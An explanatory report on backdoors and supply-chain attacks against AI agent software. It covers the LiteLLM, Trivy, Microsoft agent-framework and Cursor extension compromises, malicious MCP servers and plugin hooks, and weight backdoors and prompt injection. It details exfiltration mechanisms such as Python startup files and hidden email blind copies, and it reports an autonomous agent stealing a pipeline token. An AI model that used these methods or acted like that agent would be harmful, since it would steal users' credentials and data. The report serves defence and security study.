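# Backdoors and supply-chain vulnerabilities in the software that runs AI agents

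## What software surrounds an AI model, and what counts as a backdoor in it?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as fixing code, answering email or managing cloud servers. The model is a neural network, and most of what it can do lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A file of weights does nothing until ordinary software loads it, sends it text and acts on the text that comes back. Like any other program, that software has authors, suppliers, bugs and updates. It can also contain a backdoor, which is code that someone has hidden there to gain access or cause effects that the program's users never agreed to. Computer scientists were describing such "trapdoors" by 1967.

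The software immediately around an AI model builds the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and keeps its memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, calls this layer scaffolding. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls nearly the same thing a harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Components of A Coding Agent* (Raschka) describes the combination as a system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment.

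Barbaste and colleagues examined the scaffolding of eleven agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Even so, mini-SWE-agent's reported benchmark results are in the same range as those of far larger systems. Most of the additional code in larger agents handles safety checks, user interfaces and add-ons, so most of the places where a backdoor could be hidden have little to do with the agent's basic job.

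### One request through a coding agent

Suppose a developer opens a project and types "update this library and run the tests". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces the path such a request takes through Codex. Barbaste and colleagues found variations of the same loop in all eleven agents they examined.

Codex first builds the model's input, and the developer's seven words are the last and smallest part of it. Before them, Codex puts general instructions that OpenAI ships inside the program, a list of the tools the model may request, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, standing instructions gathered from several files, and the name of the current folder. OpenAI wrote the code that does this, and the developer may well have installed it from npm, a public store (called a registry) from which people and programs download packages or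 extensions. PyPI is a registry for Python packages, and ClawHub is one for add-ons to an agent named OpenClaw. The program runs with the developer's own rights on the machine. Some of the text it gathers has other authors, since an instruction file in the project folder comes from whoever wrote the project.

Codex then sends the whole input to a server that runs the model, usually with a key that identifies the paying account. The server's address is a setting, so a developer who wants to switch between several companies' models can enter the address of an API router, a service that passes requests and replies between an agent and one or more model providers. The router's operator wrote or picked its code, which may run entirely outside the developer's machine. The router can still read and alter both requests and replies, including the contents of any file that the agent has put into the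 input. Codex also resends the conversation with each request, so a single request late in a session can expose most of what came before.

The last piece of software in the chain is the inference engine, which loads the model's weights and computes its output from an input. Text becomes tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The engine runs these through the network, and the tokens that come out become text again. Everything the model reads or writes therefore passes through the engine. OpenAI runs the engine for its own models on its own servers, where the developer never sees it. People who use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often install an engine themselves, such as the open-source vLLM from PyPI. The engine doesn't need to open the project's files, but it usually could if it runs under the developer's account.

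The model replies with either a message for the developer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffolding to do something, such as run a command or send an email. Here the first tool call is probably a request to read the file that lists the project's libraries. A tool call is only text that names a tool and supplies the details, so nothing on the machine changes until the scaffolding acts on it.

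Scaffolding can have broad access to the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can use the project's files, its recent history of changes, and any command the user could run from the terminal. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. Four of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues compared had no sandbox. People also check fewer steps than they once did. Earlier modes of Claude Code stopped to ask the user, but since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

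Codex adds each result to the input and sends the whole input back to the model. After receiving the list of libraries, the model requests a command that installs the newer version, then one that runs the tests, and finally writes a message reporting that they pass. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. In this turn, the install command fetched code from a registry. OpenAI did not write that code, and the developer may never have heard of the people who wrote it. The test command then ran it with whatever permissions the scaffolding allows, which on an agent without a sandbox means all of the developer's permissions.

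### Servers, skills and hooks

Developers also extend their agents with parts from third parties, and these join the loop at different points.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol* presented the standard as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers had to maintain for each data source. In the example, an MCP server might fetch the ticket that asked for the library update. Some MCP servers run on another company's machines, while others are downloaded and run on the developer's own. According to the protocol project's security guidance, an attacker who controls a server on the developer's machine can execute any command with the privileges of the agent's own program. The Codex sandbox does not prevent this, because, as Bolin explains, it covers only the built-in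 command tool, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A team might write one as a checklist for upgrading libraries. Claude Code gives the model only a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the full text when a task calls for it. Skills have spread quickly, and nine of the eleven agents in the July 2026 comparison accept them, while eight accept MCP servers.

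A hook is a command that the scaffolding runs automatically when an event occurs, such as the start of a session or an edit to a file. The model does not decide whether it runs. Teams use hooks to tidy code after each change or to block dangerous commands. Anthropic warns in its technical reference that command hooks run with the user's full permissions and can modify or delete any file the user's account can access. Hooks can come in a plugin, which Anthropic's Claude Code glossary defines as a bundle of skills, hooks, MCP servers and helper agents that installs as one unit. A user who installs a plugin for one of its skills therefore also installs any hooks it contains.

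### The software supply chain

A software supply chain is everything used to create and deliver a program: the people who write its source code, the packages it depends on, the machines that build it, the registry that distributes it and the channel that updates it. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with one of these, and the compromised software reaches victims through normal distribution.

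Much of the chain consists of dependencies, the packages a program needs to run. The user picks the program, its developers pick its dependencies, and the developers of those packages pick more. A program's size is therefore a poor guide to how much code its user ends up running. A careful user could read mini-SWE-agent's 100-line core in one sitting, but that core reaches its model through LiteLLM, a package that gives programs one interface to many model providers, so the user also runs LiteLLM and its dependencies. Python and JavaScript don't give distant dependencies fewer rights by default, so a package five steps removed from the user's choice usually runs with the same access as the program itself.

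Anyone who installs an agent therefore trusts people as well as code. They rely on every maintainer in the dependency chain to act in good faith, protect their passwords and keep their build machines secure, and an attacker needs only one maintainer to fail. This reliance continues after installation. Many programs accept any recent version of a dependency, so the same install command can fetch different code next week. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven agents builds on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, and that each has its own loop. This removes one supplier, but the agents still depend on other packages.

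An agent's software supply chain also includes text. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents. Among the things that can bring malicious content across a trust boundary, it lists prompts, skills, workflows, configuration files and datasets, as well as MCP servers and ordinary dependencies.

One partial answer is provenance, a verifiable record of who built a piece of software, from what source and by what process. It lets a user check that a package came from the project whose name it bears, but it cannot show that the project's code is harmless. It is also less useful when outsiders cannot read the source. Rombaut had to exclude Claude Code because it ships as a compiled program without published source, and Barbaste and colleagues worked from a snapshot that had circulated in March 2026. Google has also replaced its open-source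 Gemini CLI with a closed program for consumers.

### Four problems that people confuse

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, usually one introduced by accident. For example, a developer might leave a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server running on a laptop when the server's author forgot to make it check who is connecting. The MCP guidance describes how an attacker could then reach the server from outside through a trick with internet addresses.

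A conventional backdoor is code that someone deliberately hid in a program. For example, a testing package might run a developer's tests but also send their cloud password to a stranger. The code alone does not always show whether a flaw was deliberate. In November 2003, Linux developers caught a two-line change to the core of their operating system that looked like a check for administrator rights. It had one equals sign where it needed two, so it granted those rights instead. The change could have passed for a typing error, but whoever added it had tampered with the system that records the project's changes. Investigators often have to rely on evidence of how the code was added to tell a backdoor from a vulnerability.

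A weight backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trained or edited into a model's weights. Usually a trigger sets it off, meaning an input or condition that activates the hidden behaviour. A coding model might write sound login pages for everyone except users whose files mention a certain company, and for them leave out the password check. A reviewer could read every line of the scaffolding and the inference engine and find nothing wrong. (Conventional backdoors can have triggers too, such as a date.)

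In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. This requires no tampering with the software or the weights. For example, the release notes of the new library could contain an instruction for AI agents to upload the project's settings file, and the agent could comply. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably keep them apart.

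One download can combine several of these. A malicious skill may contain both a harmful script and a paragraph meant to mislead the model. Truong-Le and colleagues count this as two attacks, because one works only if the model follows the text and the other only if the code runs. The distinction matters for defence. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's refusal cannot stop a malicious hook, because the scaffolding runs the command without any input from the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) states a general version as a theorem: if an agent is treated as seven layers, a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Real attacks often cross layers and may leave traces in several, which limits how widely the theorem applies. Still, a scanner that reads package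 code cannot find a backdoor stored only in a model's weights.

### Why agent software attracts attackers

Agent software can expose valuable data to an attacker. It holds the key to a paid model account, which a thief can use at the owner's expense. When it runs on a developer's machine, that machine often also holds passwords for cloud servers and code repositories. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result in unencrypted files in the user's home folder. A secret that the agent once read may therefore still be in those files, where any other program running under the same account can read it.

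Agent software is designed to run commands, so a backdoor's commands can go unnoticed among the legitimate ones. A text editor that opened a terminal, downloaded a package and contacted an unfamiliar server would look suspicious, but a coding agent may do all of that in normal use. Some of the damage is also irreversible. Claude Code can undo its edits to files, but not its actions on a remote database or a live service.

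Agent software also changes fast. Barbaste and colleagues recorded Claude Code at version 2.1.206 in July 2026. By late November, Anthropic's hooks reference mentioned version 2.1.314, more than a hundred version numbers later. Quick updates are worth accepting because they close vulnerabilities, but each one also brings new code that hardly any user will read. Approval given to an early version can carry over to later ones with different powers. When Li and colleagues added new hooks to a harmless test plugin through an update, Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for approval again.

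## How do backdoored releases of agent software reach their users?

In several attacks on agent software during 2026, the attackers got their code into official releases of projects that people already used, and the normal install and update commands delivered it. Most malware on PyPI instead arrives as a new package, often with a name very close to that of a real one, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). That approach relies on someone installing the package by mistake.

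Developers keep a project's source code in a repository, often on GitHub. To release a new version, they usually run a build pipeline (a series of automated steps, typically on rented servers) that tests the code, packs it into files and uploads them to a registry. The registry accepts the files because the upload carries the project's credential, and does not compare them with the public source code. Users' machines then fetch the new version, many of them automatically. To backdoor a release, an attacker can steal the publishing credential, take over the pipeline, tamper with a package that the project or its pipeline depends on, or break into the store that distributes the finished software.

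Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in seven months. Many agents, including mini-SWE-agent, use this package to reach their models. It is an obvious target because it gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, by PyPI's estimate, and a machine that runs it often holds keys for several model providers.

### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started in Trivy, an open-source scanner unrelated to AI that searches software for known vulnerabilities. The company Aqua Security maintains it, and many projects run it in their build pipelines. Scanners need broad access to do this work. Trend Micro points out that they can read configuration files, the build machine's memory and environment variables, which are named settings that a system passes to its programs and that often hold passwords. A compromised scanner can collect all of these using permissions its users deliberately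 gave it.

In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfigured step in Trivy's pipeline and stole a powerful access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once. An intruder can sometimes use a credential that still works to read the new ones. Trend Micro quotes the company as saying that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

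A criminal group known as TeamPCP used the surviving access on 19 March. Projects that run Trivy on GitHub usually specify a version tag, a label that Trivy's maintainers can move from one piece of code to another. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main GitHub component to malicious code, and four minutes later Trivy's release pipeline published a malicious version of the scanner itself. A project could therefore receive the attackers' code while using the same version tag it had used for months.

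In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how running Trivy as a safety check exposed the company's credentials. Their pipeline had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so it accepted whatever version was current. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing to PyPI as long-lived secrets. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need them.

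On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later. Accounts differ on how they published the packages. SOCRadar relays one account in which the poisoned pipeline built and published them itself. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) cites early evidence that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. PyPI's account of a token exposed through Trivy fits the direct upload better, but CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* notes that investigators have not released the exact pipeline run or login that connects the Trivy stage of the attack to the LiteLLM stage. In either case, LiteLLM's source code on GitHub stayed clean, so users could not have found the backdoor by reading it.

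The malicious code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It encrypted the data and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. If that failed, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there, according to SOCRadar. It also installed a program that kept checking for further code to run. If it found credentials for a cluster of servers, it tried to spread to every machine in the cluster.

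A bug in the malware led to its discovery by Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that McMahon's computer ran out of memory shortly after Python started, and McMahon traced the problem to the newly installed LiteLLM package. McMahon used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm the finding, and Willison (2026) links to the transcripts in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. Claude examined a fresh download in an isolated environment and suggested whom to contact at PyPI, which received 13 user reports in total. According to Integrity360, the attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the public discussion on GitHub with bot messages and using compromised maintainer accounts to close it.

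LiteLLM says the backdoored releases were available for about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat this. PyPI, which operates the registry, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, the step that blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence much better. Forty minutes would put the quarantine at about 11:19 UTC, but FutureSearch didn't discover the malware until 11:48, according to Integrity360's timeline. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 across all versions.

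PyPI inferred from the download rate that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs fetch the latest version each time. Pinning, which means specifying the exact version to install, protected the rest. It also protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies, because the image pinned its versions and did not use the new PyPI releases.

Datadog Security Labs traces TeamPCP's campaign from Trivy through npm packages, Aqua's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM, and then on 27 March to Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. According to PyPI's report, the secrets on a developer's machine often include tokens for publishing other packages, so each theft can let the attackers publish another backdoored release.

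### Why the code ran even when nobody used LiteLLM

Installing a Python package normally just copies its files to a folder. The code runs later, when a program imports (loads) the package. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the harmful code in version 1.82.7, the first malicious release in March, was in the part of LiteLLM that runs its gateway server and started only when a program imported that part. A developer who had installed LiteLLM for some other feature might never have triggered it.

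Version 1.82.8 removed that condition by adding a startup file. Whenever Python starts, it searches the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in ".pth", short for "path". These files mainly list other folders where Python should look for packages, but Python also runs certain lines in them as code, which some developer tools depend on. It does this before running the user's program. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Python, because Python is designed to let a package that includes such a file run code at every start.

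The file affects every program that uses the same Python installation, so the relevant check is whether anything installed LiteLLM on the machine, not whether a developer's project mentions it. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, found 1,705 packages on PyPI that could have installed the malicious version as a dependency, according to a summary on daily.dev. One of them, the AI programming library DSPy, has about 5 million downloads a month. SOCRadar also lists CrewAI and OpenHands, two projects that people use to build or run agents. Users of any of these could have received the malware without having heard of LiteLLM.

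Startup files also get around the common precaution of setting the package installer to block scripts during installation, because they run later, the next time Python starts. That usually happens soon, since pip, Python's standard installer, is itself a Python program. A coding agent that runs a project's tests after each edit may start Python dozens of times in an afternoon.

The mechanism also caused the crash on McMahon's machine. The malicious code launched a second copy of Python to carry out the theft. That copy read the startup file as it started and launched a third, and the chain continued until the memory was full. Snyk considers this an accident. SOCRadar thinks the theft would have gone on much longer without the crash. That seems right, since the code was meant to run silently and the published accounts mention nothing else that would have alerted an ordinary user.

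### October 2026: one intruder, two approvals

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its publishing pipeline and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which lets a named pipeline upload packages using short-lived tokens. A thief can no longer copy a password from such a pipeline and use it weeks later, but whoever controls the pipeline can still publish. In October an attacker gained that control, and on the 21st LiteLLM's own pipeline, in the company's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0.

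The events that led to the release began almost five months earlier. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account, which corrects some of its statements from the first day. On 27 May, a configuration file containing a master key was added to one of the company's public repositories. The key gave access to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but they never revoked the master key.

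The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes. Someone had given the platform a token from the account of the person who owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. It carried all of that person's rights, including access to every repository the company owned. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token. GitHub treats this kind of token as proof that its holder has already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not require a second factor again, even for sensitive changes.

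The attacker then extracted the pipeline's secrets by adding code to side branches of internal repositories. This gave the attacker tokens for two more accounts, both belonging to engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also gained access to several other internal systems and mainly searched them for keys to model providers.

LiteLLM keeps its release pipeline in a separate repository with strict rules about who may approve changes. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the pipeline fetch the package from a malicious source, but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change.

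LiteLLM also normally requires an authorised engineer to start each release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could release more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Jensen and Wang note that even if the two-person rule had not already been relaxed, someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it. The rule checked that two accounts had agreed, and one intruder controlled both. They believe the attacker used two accounts because that would attract less attention in the logs. Stricter approval might still have helped by forcing the attacker to do something more noticeable.

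The March and October incidents also both involved an incomplete clean-up. Aqua Security replaced its credentials after the February theft but left the attackers a way to obtain some of the new ones. LiteLLM removed a leaked file but did not disable the key in it. Aqua knew about its leak about three weeks before the malicious release, and LiteLLM knew about its own nearly five months before.

The malicious version went out at 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped serving the package by 13:23. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Docker users were safe in March, but this time the pipeline itself built the images. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the cloud security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about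 49,000.

Version 1.107.0 used a startup file again. The code took cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and the login files of AI development tools, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). On machines that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, it also targeted the stored credentials for model providers. A second part kept running in the background, checked a GitHub page every hour for an address and ran whatever code that address supplied, which would have let the attacker send new instructions later.

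### Microsoft's framework, Cursor's marketplace and Mastra

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework on PyPI, 33 minutes apart. Microsoft maintains this package as the main way to install its open-source toolkit for building agents. Both versions used startup files, under different names. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reported the next day that it was still unclear how the attacker had gained publishing access.

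The malicious code in agent-framework copied stored credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud, code repositories and package registries. It also requested temporary access tokens from Azure, which provides them to programs running on the platform. The security company SafeDep pointed out that replacing stored secrets does not cover these tokens, so an affected organisation would have to deal with them separately.

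On 29 October, the extension marketplace for Cursor, a code editor with AI features, delivered an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The copy carried Anthropic's name and a plausible version number, with 66 lines of malicious code in front of the real extension. Investigators traced the problem to a compromise of the marketplace, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Because the attackers did not need access to Anthropic's release process, even perfect security for its source code and publishing accounts would not have kept the malware from reaching users.

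The altered extension was a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the user's computer, labeled to look like part of a monitoring service. It then tried to switch on remote login and open a connection through which the attacker could enter. It also sent out a description of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets. Cursor found that switching on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines. The attacker could not have logged in to those machines, but the key and the code that kept the malware running remained on them.

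Cursor says the attack exposed at most 5,000 users, who installed the extension between about 2:27 a.m. and 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, whose researchers disclosed the attack, said the extension "was pulled very quickly", but it was available for about eleven hours, more than four times as long as the March LiteLLM releases. Gile also warned that anyone with automatic updates turned on could have received the extension without doing anything.

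The June 2026 compromise of Mastra, an open-source framework for building agents, used an added dependency. An attacker who adds a dependency can put the harmful code in a separate package and leave the framework's own code unchanged. A reviewer who compares the new release with the last one then sees only one extra name in the dependency list, which changes often.

A project can also avoid a poisoned package by not depending on it. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the AI company Mistral's official Python library. LiteLLM offers access to Mistral's models, but it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install the library, so the attack did not affect it.

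| Case | Entry route | Time available | Exposure | What the code took | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 24 March | Publishing credential stolen through the Trivy scanner | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000 downloads | Cloud, database and login credentials, model provider keys | The malware crashed a user's computer |
| LiteLLM, 21 October | Release pipeline, run with stolen GitHub tokens | About 1 h 45 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min for Docker images | About 49,000 downloads | Cloud credentials, private keys, browser data, AI tool logins | LiteLLM noticed after nearly 80 minutes |
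| agent-framework, 17 November | Publishing access, obtained by unknown means | PyPI had quarantined both versions by 18 November | No published count | Stored credentials, plus new tokens requested from Azure | Several security companies reported it |
| Claude Code extension, 29 October | Compromised Cursor marketplace | About 11 h | At most 5,000 users | Machine details and names of secrets; attempted remote login | OpenSourceMalware's researchers disclosed it |

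### Downloads, exposed organisations and victims

The download figures count every time a file is downloaded. One build server that reinstalls its packages for every job can add hundreds of downloads, while a company that keeps an internal copy of PyPI may download a file once and pass it to many machines. The 119,000 downloads in March could therefore represent far fewer affected organisations, and nobody has published a reliable way to estimate the number of organisations from the number of downloads.

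A different figure for March became widely known in August, when CloudSEK obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. The files matched more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that this is not a count of victims, since a match means only that a captured file seems to come from an organisation's systems, whether or not anyone used the secrets in it. The number of secrets is also a poor guide to the damage, as one organisation's 3,459 exposed secrets came from just six files.

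Most of this exposure did not come from LiteLLM either. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95 percent) showed signs of data collection before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers published their version of Trivy. Data from the remaining 100 or so organisations first appeared on or after 24 March, and Trivy may account for some of those too. SOCRadar's headline nevertheless describes a LiteLLM attack that exposed more than 2,500 companies.

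In a sample of 30,353 repositories, GitGuardian identified 474 that had run the malicious Trivy component on 19 or 20 March, including some that belonged to Microsoft and NASA. Each run gave the attackers a chance to read whatever secrets the project had made available to that job.

Confirmed intrusions are much rarer in the public record. In the clearest case, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers had used the Trivy stage to get into a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Within about four and a half hours of the October release's upload, Wiz observed someone testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models the accounts could run. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. The testing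 shows that at least some of the October thefts succeeded, although by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The absence of confirmed victims is weak reassurance, because some organisations will not know they had the package and others have no reason to announce it. Attackers can also use stolen credentials until their owners replace them. By August, SOCRadar had found a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from the TeamPCP campaign. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of the group.

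## How do third-party tools and plugins carry backdoors?

The attackers who backdoored LiteLLM first had to break into a project that people already trusted. Someone who publishes a new tool for agents can skip that step, because users will install a tool that looks useful and give it access to their machines.

### What happens when an agent starts a tool

To add an MCP server, a user typically copies a few lines into the agent's configuration file to specify which program to start. The scaffolding then starts that program under the user's account. The server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and the scaffolding adds the list to the model's input. When the model requests a tool, the scaffolding passes the inputs to the server, which runs its own code and returns text.

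The model receives a tool's description and the text the tool returns, but not the server's code unless someone has the agent open the file. Nothing in this exchange checks that the description matches the code.

The server can also access far more than the model passes to it. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that a tool usually doesn't receive the user's request or the rest of the conversation, but can read the same files as the agent, including stored memory and passwords. On Claude Code, a local server can still read the conversation from the saved session files. A malicious tool runs as part of the agent's normal operation, so it doesn't need to exploit a flaw first, which traditional malware often has to do.

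### An email tool that sent extra copies

Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, wrote an MCP server that lets agents send email. It put the code on GitHub but not on npm. On 15 September 2025, someone else published a copy on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark later said it had no involvement with the package.

The copy worked as advertised. Then version 1.0.16, released on 17 September (The Hacker News, 2025), added one line that blind-copied outgoing emails to an outside address. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, called the backdoor "embarrassingly simple".

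Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the code of a later version, which shows why neither the model nor a careful user would have noticed the blind copy. The tool for sending an email accepts a recipient, a subject, the text and a few optional details, but it has no blind-copy field, so the model could neither set nor see one. After sending, the server correctly reports success, a message number, the recipient and the subject. Even a user who approved every tool call by hand would have seen only an ordinary email.

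A firewall on the user's machine would not have helped much either, because the only connection needed was the one to Postmark, which the tool required anyway. The server passed the email and the extra address to Postmark, and Postmark's own systems delivered both copies. The extra address did appear in the email logs, where Postmark and Snyk told users to look.

Snyk's timeline puts the package's first version and the backdoor only about two days apart. Koi describes a tool that worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routines, and Postmark's notice says the attacker built trust over those versions, but the version number suggested a track record that the package didn't have. The short interval also counts against Koi's speculation that an honest developer had a change of heart. Whoever copied the code under Postmark's name more likely planned the backdoor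 from the start, though the developer never answered Koi's questions and deleted the package.

Koi estimated that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It took 1,500 weekly downloads, guessed that a fifth were in active use, treated each of those as a separate organisation and assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each. Koi calls this a "guestimate". The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, and some of those probably came from automated systems that copy or scan every new npm release. In the version that Snyk published, the separate tool for sending emails from templates didn't contain the extra line. Companies often use templates for password resets and invoices, two of the kinds of email that Koi lists as stolen. The real number of stolen emails may therefore be much lower, but nobody has published a count. Even after the package was deleted from npm, installed copies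 kept sending emails to the attacker until users removed them.

In a more ambitious case, attackers backdoored an entire working coding agent. KIberblick's *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm* (2026) describes a fake start-up programme called Apex that spent months offering free AI credits to cryptocurrency companies. Its npm package was a copy of an existing agent, Oh My Pi, with 1,351 of 1,363 files unchanged. The other 12 redirected every model request to the attackers' server, while the user still seemed to be connected to the usual API router. In a test by Elastic Security Labs, the agent read a local file once, and the file's contents went to that server. Agents normally send the files they read to a model, so the backdoor only had to change the destination.

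### Code that runs before the first tool call

Many agents ask the user for approval before making a tool call. This protects the user only if the harmful code doesn't run until a tool is called.

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers on GitHub. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), they posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. A user had to download one and add it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. As soon as the agent started the server, it began a hidden background task.

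When Apiiro ran a server on an isolated Windows machine, the server installed its dependencies, fetched an encrypted program after about 18 seconds and loaded it into memory. On a later start this took about 7 seconds, so the malware could be running before the user finished typing a request. The attack didn't need a flaw in the agent or text to mislead the model.

The program it fetched was a stealer, which collects saved passwords and similar data. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that it targeted about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications. The stealer also installed a clipboard hijacker. Cryptocurrency addresses are long, so people usually copy and paste them, and the hijacker replaced a copied address with one of 23 that belonged to the attackers.

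Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900, at the prices of 16 November, after Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. This figure measures money received rather than victims' losses, and Apiiro did not publish a number of victims. Much of the money may have come through repositories other than the two MCP servers, because the same operation had 36 repositories online when Apiiro reported it, and most of the others posed as trading bots, wallet tools and similar software. The figure also leaves out anything the attackers gained with stolen passwords or keys. Apiiro saw three other wallets emptied within minutes of receiving just enough money to cover transaction fees, which it took as a sign that the attackers held the keys.

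The usual ways of judging an unfamiliar project would have misled a cautious developer. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded changes, which made the projects look actively maintained. Users downloaded the servers directly from GitHub, so scanners that check packages on npm or PyPI missed them.

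Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) traced about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to an operation separate from the one Apiiro found. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. Public catalogues of AI tools listed these fakes more than 600 times, so a listing is poor evidence that anyone has examined the code.

Harmful code can run even earlier, during installation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of security problems in open-source packages, describes a fake GitHub server on npm with a name close to the official one. When installed, it sent out the machine's name and the current folder, even if the user never connected it to an agent.

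### Plugins that gain hooks through an update

A user can inspect a plugin before installing it and find nothing wrong because the first version is harmless, but a later update can add a harmful hook.

Li and colleagues tested how well such updates work on seven agents: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenCode, OpenHarness, Hermes and WorkBuddy. They assumed an attacker who controls only the plugin's description, version number and hooks, and has no access to the victim's machine or the model's input. They wrote 40 attack cases with ten aims, such as stealing credentials, altering source code or loosening the agent's own restrictions. They ran every case on 25 combinations of agent and model, for a total of 1,000 runs, all in disposable environments with fake data.

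A run counted as a success only if checks outside the agent confirmed the full planned effect. Of 1,000 runs, 770 (77.0 percent) succeeded, 34 had part of the effect and 196 failed. No agent explicitly blocked any run. The hooks fired in only about 82 percent of runs, so most of the unsuccessful attacks seem to have failed because the hook never started, not because a defence stopped its command.

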